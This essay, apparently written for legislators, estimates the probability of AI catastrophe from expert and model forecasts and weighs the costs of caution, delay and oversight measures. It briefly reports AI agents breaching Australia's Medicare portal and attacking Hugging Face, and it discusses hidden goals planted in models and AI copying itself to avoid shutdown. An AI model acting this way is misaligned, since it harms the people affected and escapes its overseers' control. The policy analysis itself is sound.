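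- AI clearly beats teams of trained people at forecasting elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor predict it won't.

Others should make a believer less worried:

- Several new generations of models get better at checkable tasks but no better at open-ended research.
- The pace of research falls back even though companies use more AI.
- Auditors reliably find hidden aims that other researchers have planted in very capable models.
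- Training a model to behave well keeps working in situations unlike the training, as models become more capable.

A missed deadline should also count against a forecast, in proportion to how confident the forecast was. Suppose a legislator is evenly split between Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and a view that puts the chance at 2%. If AI development continues at full speed for that year and superintelligence doesn't arrive, the legislator's confidence in Christiano's view should fall from 50% to about 40%.

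## Putting a probability on catastrophe

Someone has to state a probability of AI catastrophe before evidence can raise or lower it. A legislator can estimate that probability in four steps, by specifying the outcome and the date, splitting the question into conditions that are easier to judge, comparing the answer with several groups' forecasts, and stating a range and what would change it. Other people can then see which step they disagree with, although the result isn't a measurement.

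### Fixing the outcome and the date

Hinton's 10% to 20% is among the most quoted p(doom) figures, though he has called it a "wild guess." In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he gave it as the chance of an AI takeover. Axios reports it as the chance of human extinction, a different outcome. For example, if a quarter of AI takeovers led to extinction, a 15% chance of takeover would mean a just under 4% chance of extinction.

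Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, complained in September 2026 that the number isn't based on science or research. Hinton replied in a Guardian interview that he wasn't predicting anything but wanted people to know that something extremely serious could happen, according to 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). He compared the risk to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. Hinton therefore largely concedes Huang's point about method. He also told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk but that it would be foolish to put it at only 1%, as 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026) reports. Those two claims are hard to reconcile, because calling 1% too low is itself an estimate.

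Other well-known estimates are for different outcomes. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly," which could mean many things short of extinction. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites the remark as a 25% chance of human extinction.

A low threshold can make a forecast sound much worse than it is. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without new precautions. But the study counted $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe, which is less than Hurricane Katrina caused. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities, or do harm that might kill millions, within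 five years.

To be usable, a forecasting question must describe an event that people can later check, such as AI directly causing a global catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dead within five years) before the end of 2100. This example excludes futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, so those need a separate probability estimate.

### What the expert panel forecast in 2026

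The institute's LEAP panel answered this question in its ninth survey, from May 19 to June 10, 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. Its co-authors include Narayanan, who argued for treating AI as a normal technology, so the project is not run only by people who expect disaster.

The survey described two scenarios for 2030. With slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these median expert forecasts:

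| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a global catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI causes a global catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of the risk of global catastrophe from all causes | about 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
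| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk of catastrophe by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this is mainly because society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about how bad things would get. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before one killed a tenth of humanity.

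Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk to a fifth. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) uses an election to explain why. A bad economy may help the opposition win and then persist afterward, so a forecast of a bad economy "if the opposition wins" doesn't show that the opposition would cause it. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress may also be one in which governments have failed to regulate AI or are racing each other, and those conditions could account for part of the fivefold difference.

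The panel thought smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public only 35%. Both expert groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, and a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying these odds by the experts' 62% gives an overall chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be an AI error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack.

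The cybercrime forecast can be checked soonest. Reported losses in the United States doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, so the slow scenario implies slower growth than in those three years. The experts saw a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more in 2031 if progress is rapid.

The Economist Intelligence Unit currently classifies two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The experts expected about the same number in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, however, they gave a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will have become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that at least three will.

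They also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

### Weighting the scenarios

Suppose a legislator gives rapid progress a 30% chance and slow progress 70%. The panel's figures for 2100 then combine as follows:

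0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%

The panel's median for 2100, with no scenario specified, was 5%. A legislator who thought rapid progress 80% likely would get 8.4%. Any weighting of the scenarios gives an answer between 2% and 10%, so anyone whose estimate falls outside that range disagrees with the panel about how dangerous AI is, regardless of how fast they expect progress to be.

The 4.4% is only a rough guide, because mixing two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the mixtures. Suppose three experts estimate the risk under slow and rapid progress. The first says 0% and 10%, the second says 2% and 5%, and the third says 4% and 40%. Their medians are 2% and 10%, the same as the panel's, so mixing them gives 4.4%. But if each expert applies the same weights to their own estimates, the results are 3%, 2.9% and 14.8%, with a median of 3% and an average of 6.9%. Real experts would also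 choose different weights, and those who expect rapid progress may also consider it the most dangerous. The calculation also leaves out every scenario between slow and rapid progress.

### The four survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne break the question into four ways humanity might survive. Technical barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would. AI destroys humanity only if all four fail.

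If each rescue has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If each has only a 10% chance, doom is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. At 90% it is one in ten thousand. Someone who trusts alignment most might give the four rescues chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, which leaves 21.6%. (The paper contains one slip. Chances of rescue between 5% and 25% leave doom between 32% and 81%, and the paper gives the lower figure as 24%.)

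Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, perhaps at least 5%. If there is a 20% chance that neither technical barriers nor a ban stops powerful AI, then keeping the probability of doom below 5% requires at least 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will work. The arithmetic is right, but their 5% isn't comparable with the LEAP panel's because they consider the next few thousand years and count a lasting loss of human autonomy as doom.

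The number of stages also affects the estimate when people answer 50% simply because they don't know. Adding a fifth rescue, some defense nobody has thought of yet, would cut the estimate from 6% to 3% without any new evidence.

The most serious misuse of the model is treating linked steps as independent. Suppose catastrophe happens only if four rescues all fail, and powerful AI is equally likely to be easy to survive, so that each rescue works 90% of the time, or hard to survive, so that each works 10% of the time. Each rescue then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the four chances of failure suggests a 6% chance of doom. But the chance of doom is 0.01% in the easy case and 66% in the hard case, which averages to about 33%. Once three rescues have failed, the case is almost certainly the hard one, so the fourth has only about a 10% chance of working.

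The real steps are probably linked in this way. A race that prevents governments from agreeing on a ban would also leave companies less time for alignment and oversight.

### Comparing several groups

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent months forecasting and trying to change each other's minds. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. Superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. AI experts put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

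By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved, and the institute compared the forecasts with the outcomes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%.

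Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so the check doesn't show that the superforecasters are also wrong about extinction. Across all the subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended current trends. The superforecasters expected slower AI progress, but that explains only part of the gap. When they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of AI extinction rose more than fourfold, to about 1%, still below the experts' 3%.

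The Forecasting Research Institute then brought 11 skeptics and 11 worried experts together for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. It reports that the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed. Both groups also thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100.

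The two groups disagreed most about timing. The worried group expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics expected this by 2450. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, which included very low human well-being. The estimates also depended on the definition of catastrophe. The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years as an existential catastrophe. When the skeptics were asked instead whether more than 60% of people would die within five years, their estimate rose from 0.12% to 1%. Some of them considered 1% a high risk.

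The best-known survey of AI researchers is now mainly of historical interest, because it dates from the fall of 2023. It asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

AI models also make these forecasts now. On September 10, 2026, the median forecasts from four leading models on the institute's new dashboard put the risk of a global catastrophe from AI at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. One reason to take the dashboard seriously is that AI matched superforecasters in July on the institute's benchmark of ordinary questions. However, Alexander notes that models did worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year ago, and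 that human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the question from the 2023 survey. Their median estimate was 10%. Nine in ten models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, while nine in ten researchers gave estimates between 0% and 70%. Expensive models typically gave higher estimates than cheap ones, at 13% compared with 7%.

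| Group | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 12.3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Skeptics, 2023 | Extinction or near-permanent collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |
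| Worried experts, 2023 | Extinction or near-permanent collapse | 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 10% |

Averaging the last column would be a mistake, since it mixes four outcomes and two kinds of deadline.

### Who answers, and what they have read

People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to work on preventing it, so surveys of AI safety workers tend to produce high estimates. Before a 2026 summit for leaders in that field, 59 attendees gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The organizers acknowledged that this figure describes the people invited. Selection also affected the 2022 tournament. Effective altruism is a movement that has long worried about AI, and 42% of the tournament's experts had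 attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the 2023 collaboration, the organizers picked people because they disagreed, so neither 20% nor 0.12% represents any wider population.

Wording can matter even more. In surveys connected with the 2022 tournament, the public's median estimate of the risk of extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question asked for odds instead of a percentage and gave different examples. AI researchers were inconsistent too. In the 2023 survey, their median estimate of the risk that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment in any way was 5%, but a separate group gave a median of 10% when asked the narrower question of whether this would result from people's inability to control AI.

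In an early LEAP question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panelists would later choose the slow, moderate or rapid scenario as closest to reality, and it first reported the answers as if they were the probabilities of each scenario. Someone can be nearly certain that 30% of a panel will choose "rapid" without thinking that rapid progress has a 30% chance. The institute corrected its account after readers objected, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records. Anyone who uses scenario weights from a survey should check how the question was worded.

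Forecasts are also weaker evidence when the forecasters have read the same things. The 2022 tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%. Kauk warns that the language models' answers are not independent judgments, because their training data probably included published surveys. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, averaging all 241 would be about as accurate as averaging two independent ones (241 ÷ (1 + 240 × 0.5) ≈ 2). The dashboard's models do their own web research and can find the human forecasts, so their answers can only partly confirm those forecasts.

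### Stating a range and what would change it

A reasonable estimate from this evidence is a 1% to 10% chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050, with a best guess of 3%. The 3% gives slow and rapid progress equal weight. That is more weight on rapid progress than the panel's own 2% implies, because the panel answered before METR's study of faster research at Anthropic and because forecasters have mostly underestimated AI. The 1% is the panel's figure for slow progress. The 10% allows for the dashboard's 6% and for the possibility that worried insiders such as Hubinger know something the panel doesn't. Someone who finds Christiano's argument convincing should go above 10%, and someone who shares the skeptics' view of how slowly the world changes could go below 1%.

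The statement should also include the evidence that would change it. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both sides was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

Suppose the legislator with a best guess of 3% thinks there is a 20% chance of such a finding by the end of 2028, and would raise the estimate to 9% if it came. If it doesn't come, the estimate has to fall to 1.5%, because 0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 1.5% = 3%. Someone who would raise the estimate after the finding but wouldn't lower it if the finding didn't come should already have a higher estimate.

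## Deciding how much caution is worth

Knowing only that the chance of catastrophe is 3%, a legislator can't decide how much to spend or how long to wait. That decision also depends on what people would lose, how much of the risk a measure would remove, and how much money and delay it would require. Even with a rough probability, legislators can work out what a measure must achieve to be worthwhile.

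### What it is worth to remove a risk

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. The figure reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person (0.01 × $10 million), which exceeds the United States' annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

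If a global catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, a 3% chance of one gives each person a 0.3% chance of dying from it. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing that risk would be worth $30,000 per person.

These sums are the most anyone should pay to remove the whole risk. A program that only lowers a 1% risk to 0.9% is worth $10,000 a person. A program breaks even if it lowers each person's chance of dying by its cost per person divided by $10 million. A $10 billion American program costs about $29 a person, so to break even it has to lower each American's chance of dying by about 3 in a million. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 a person, so it has to lower the risk by 0.085 percentage points.

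### Jones's two models

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to calculate the best budget. He starts from Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of Americans and led the country to give up nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and AI safety for ten years, after which AI may kill everyone, with a baseline probability of 1%. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and each year's worth of GDP spent halves the removable risk that remains. The model excludes the welfare of future generations.

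In the March 2025 draft, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade. That adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, which cuts the removable part of the risk from 0.5 percentage points to 0.17 (0.5 × 0.5^1.58) and the total risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best budget falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to zero if it is 0.1%. It is also zero if safety work can remove only a tenth of the risk. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of them.

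Spending 15.8% of GDP fails the test that Jones began with, because ten years of it would cost about $134,000 per person and reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model apparently counts the safety gained from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If it counted all ten years of lost consumption and kept its other assumptions, the best budget would be zero at a 1% risk and about 8% of GDP at a 5% risk.

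Even with this result, Jones could still be right that society spends too little, because the first well-chosen projects could achieve far more per dollar than the model assumes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also argues that society spends too little. But Jones had to guess how effective the spending would be, and the result shows how much a budget depends on that effectiveness.

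An earlier model concerns whether to use AI at all. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth from 2% a year to 10%. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income adds almost as much to well-being as the one before, a risk of up to 35% is worth taking. If each doubling adds half as much as the last, the limit falls to 4.9%, and if it adds a quarter as much, to 1.9%. In these last two cases well-being has a ceiling, so even infinite income would raise the limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%.

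Longer lives make more difference than wealth, because someone who already has plenty of money gains little from more of it but still gains a great deal from another century of life. If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the limits of 4.9% and 1.9% would rise to 29% and 26.5%.

This model compares using AI now with never using it, so it leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds that option and economic growth that doesn't depend on AI, and finds that such growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

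### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million people die each year out of some 8.2 billion, or 0.73%. Suppose superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then result in 60 million deaths, the same as the expected number from a 0.73% risk of extinction. The delay would therefore save as many lives as it lost, in expectation, if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.73 percentage points.

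How demanding that is depends on the initial risk:

| Risk of extinction without the delay | Share of that risk a year's delay must remove |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73% |
| 3% | 24% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 4% |

The calculation favors superintelligence by assuming it would prevent every death immediately, which it could not do. New medicines would need trials and factories, and people would still have accidents. If superintelligence prevented only half of deaths at first, the break-even point would drop to about 0.37 points. Counting future generations also strengthens the case for delay. If one future generation the size of today's counts equally, the loss from extinction doubles while the loss from delay stays the same, which again gives 0.37 points.

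The break-even point can also depend on how many years of life each person loses. Most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose those who die would otherwise have lived another 12 years on average, while a typical person alive today has 40 years left. Measured in years of life, the break-even point is then 0.22 points. But if superintelligence let everyone live for centuries, an 80-year-old who died before it arrived would lose about as much as a 20-year-old who did, and the break-even point would return to about 0.73.

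In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people already alive and assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The second figure is the average lifespan if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy if the risk that it kills them is below 97%, because (1 − risk) × 1,400 is then more than 40. This limit depends on the very long lives he assumes, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years.

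The 97% figure is easy to misuse because it compares launching now with never launching. In Bostrom's later models, people can wait while safety improves, and waiting is often the better choice. With an initial risk of 20%, the best delay is about eight months if the risk falls by a tenth each year, and 2.6 years if it falls by half each year. With an initial risk of 1%, launching at once is best unless safety improves extremely quickly.

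However, Bostrom's formula overstates the harm of a short delay. To give people an average of 40 more years, it assumes that 2.5% of them die every year from the start, more than three times the actual rate. Using the actual rate lengthens the eight-month delay to roughly ten years. If the initial risk is 5% and falls by a tenth each year, launching at once is still best, because the first year of waiting would reduce the risk by only half a percentage point.

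In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström considers *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for speeding up AI and finds that position abhorrent. In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that considering only existing people is not the view he would hold all things considered. A legislator who cares about future generations should therefore treat the paper's delays as too short.

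How much a year of safety research reduces the risk matters more than any of these refinements, and nobody has measured it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works through a scenario that assumes a 75% risk at full speed. To keep the monthly risk under a fixed ceiling, safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. At 2.9 months per halving, that takes about 17 months, which fits within the 30 months the scenario allows for development. If research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, and no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

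### Precaution when the probabilities are disputed

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting before the evidence is complete. In the mild version from the 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require regulating a possibly risky activity unless the people responsible for it can show that it is safe.

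In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strong version of the principle as "literally paralyzing" because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Applied to AI, it would forbid both releasing a system that might kill people and withholding one that might cure them.

Sunstein's narrower alternative, in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), is to take special precautions against the worst outcomes when a catastrophe is possible. He argues that people sometimes fail to grasp the expected value of enormous losses, and that politicians put off measures that impose burdens now for benefits much later. He also distinguishes risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't.

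One rule for real uncertainty is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson thinks AI is a prime example of where to use it. Sunstein's *‘We simply do not know’* is more cautious about applying the rule. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin made sense when people can't judge the probabilities, care little about the gains they give up, and face an alternative they could hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic.

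Inexpensive precautions meet the condition about gains, but a permanent ban on advanced AI doesn't, because people would care a great deal about the lost cures and income. Maximin also fails as a general policy, because a country that spent everything it could on preventing one possible catastrophe would have nothing left for preventing the others.

People can often decide without settling on an exact probability. Sunstein recommends break-even analysis when they can agree on a range, such as 1% to 5%. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting even at the low end of that range.

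The same method can show which disagreements about AI matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration, skeptics put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12% and the worried group put it at 20%. Suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone and a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. At $100 a person, the measure is worthwhile if the risk exceeds 0.01%, so both groups should support it. At $20,000 a person, the risk has to exceed 2%, so the groups will disagree.

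### Keeping options open

In economics, option value is the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should be willing to pay to keep the option of preventing it later. Option value often justifies a delay that would look too expensive if nobody expected to learn from it.

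In a hypothetical example, a developer has a new system that is worth 100 points if it is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous, and nobody can recall it after release. Waiting a year to test it reduces the value of a safe system to 90. The test catches a dangerous system 80% of the time and never fails a safe one. A system that fails is never released and scores zero.

| What the developer does | Expected score at 1% danger | Expected score at 5% danger |
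|---|---|---|
| Releases now | 89 | 45 |
| Waits, and releases only if the system passes | 87.1 | 75.5 |
| Waits, then releases whatever the result | 79.1 | 35.5 |

Waiting for the test is clearly better at 5%, while releasing now is slightly better at 1%. A cheaper or more accurate test would make waiting better at 1% too. Waiting is the worst option if the developer ignores the result. Bostrom makes the same point about his model of safety testing, in which a good policy is to launch early after encouraging tests and late after worrying ones.

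Delay can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. People who die waiting for a cure can't be brought back, and a temporary ban could become permanent. Option value is therefore a reason to prefer precautions that governments can undo, such as a delay that ends on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it.

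### Objections at 1% and 5%

Expected-value reasoning can lead to absurd results when the stakes have no limit. In a problem Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to torture a trillion people by magic unless you hand over your wallet. You think the threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can raise the number of victims until the expected loss exceeds the value of the wallet. In AI policy, someone could claim that 10^20 future people are at stake, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them is worth 100 million lives.

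This objection is strong against arguments that depend on tiny probabilities and vast future populations, but it has little force against a 1% or 5% risk to people now alive. A 1% chance of extinction means 82 million expected deaths, and people routinely insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They think democratic governments should not be guided by one prominent argument based on the interests of future generations, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people today.

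The promise of enormous benefits from AI can distort a decision as easily as the threat of enormous harm, so enthusiasts can make this mistake too. If well-being rises without limit as income grows, Jones's model implies that infinite income would justify any risk of extinction short of certainty, a conclusion he finds unappealing.

The objection that caution can also cause catastrophes is harder to dismiss. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including secret military projects and an enforcement system that becomes oppressive. A pause would also delay any help AI could give against other dangers, such as pandemics. If a measure lowers the risk from AI by 0.5 percentage points but raises other catastrophic risks by 0.3, it lowers the total risk by only 0.2 points, whatever the initial risk. The objection is strongest when the initial risk from AI is 1%, because there is less risk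 to remove, but it also applies at 5%. It matters most for measures that stop or control AI development, and much less for those that would help in many kinds of disaster.

Critics also say that the risk estimates are too poorly founded to guide policy. Tokson replies to a version of this argument from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that governments have acted on climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to wait for precise figures. But he also writes that most AI experts put the risk of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more, while the median answer to the broader question in the 2023 survey was 5%.

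False precision does the most harm when a decision is close, and the least certain number is often how well a measure would work. If the risk of extinction is 1%, a year's delay has to remove nearly three-quarters of that risk to break even, which is a lot to expect from a year's research. If the risk is 5%, the delay has to remove 15% of it, and nobody knows whether it would. The $10 billion program is a much easier decision because it breaks even by removing 0.03% of a 1% risk, or 0.006% of a 5% risk.

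## Choosing preparations that do not slow AI development

Many precautions don't require anyone to delay a model. A hospital that installs security fixes within days is safer from criminals, hostile governments and runaway AI agents, and it benefits even if superintelligence never arrives. A legislator who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% can therefore support many of the same measures as one who puts it at 10%.

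### What can't wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the "all or nothing" view that alignment is the only problem worth working on now, even though a superintelligence that did what people asked could presumably design better vaccines and write better laws than we can. They expect AI that can do research to compress decades of progress into years or months, so that governments would face one hard-to-reverse decision after another. Some of the resulting problems will arise before AI is good enough to help, and some chances to act will disappear early. People can also act now to change when they get AI's help and how they use it.

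By this reasoning, a government can leave the design of a vaccine against an unknown virus to future AI, but it should build the factory now, because construction takes years. It can also put off writing detailed technical standards until it knows more about the systems they would cover. It should start establishing legal powers now, because a legislature may take a year to pass a law even if AI can draft it in a minute. Rules about whose orders a government's AI follows are more urgent, because a leader who already controls that AI could block them.

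The table gives a rough judgment of how much six measures help against each threat model. None of the measures would help much against a superintelligence that had already taken control.

| Measure | Loss of control | Misuse | Seized power or war | Gradual erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing what companies have built | A lot | A lot | Some | Little |
| Learning of incidents quickly | A lot | Some | Little | Little |
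| A rehearsed emergency plan | Some | A lot | Some | Some |
| Securing models against theft | Some | A lot | Some | Little |
| Biological and cyber defenses | Some | A lot | Some | Little |
| Guarding against concentrated power | Little | Little | A lot | A lot |

### Seeing what companies have built

Governments need to know about the models companies use internally, because these models can cause harm before any release. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

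California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and New York's RAISE Act follows on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Both laws require large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model, requirements that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as identical. A catastrophic risk here is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give New York a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

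Neither California nor New York decides how safe a model has to be. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own plan, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The act defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the first penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

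The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires developers of such models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can demand information and test the models itself. Under the act's timetable, the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

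The American federal government relies on AI companies' cooperation. A June 2026 executive order set up vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that companies can decline to take part.

Inspecting AI companies is cheap compared with the work being inspected. METR's study of Anthropic used two and a half staff for eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. Doing the same at five companies every quarter would take about 11 person-years and cost about $4.2 million, at $400,000 per person-year. Access is harder to get than money, and a government that relies on companies to grant it voluntarily can lose that access when it is most needed.

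A dispute about OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, was a test of how much outsiders can see inside the company. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied the report. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as biological and cyber risk. Constantin originally wrote that no single team had a full view of the risks anymore, while OpenAI said that all these senior staff report to its head of safety.

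The reorganization doesn't show that OpenAI became less careful. The company issued its warning about Astra afterward, on August 7, so somebody was still making these assessments. But the public had to rely on a newspaper's sources and a spokesperson to learn who was responsible. A regulator could find this out by asking who can stop a release, how many people work on each risk and when those people last overruled a product team. Whatever the company calls the team, being unable to answer within a day is a sign of trouble.

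### Learning of incidents quickly

The Medicare breach took place on June 19. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, after a review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs." OpenAI then waited until September 10 to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent.

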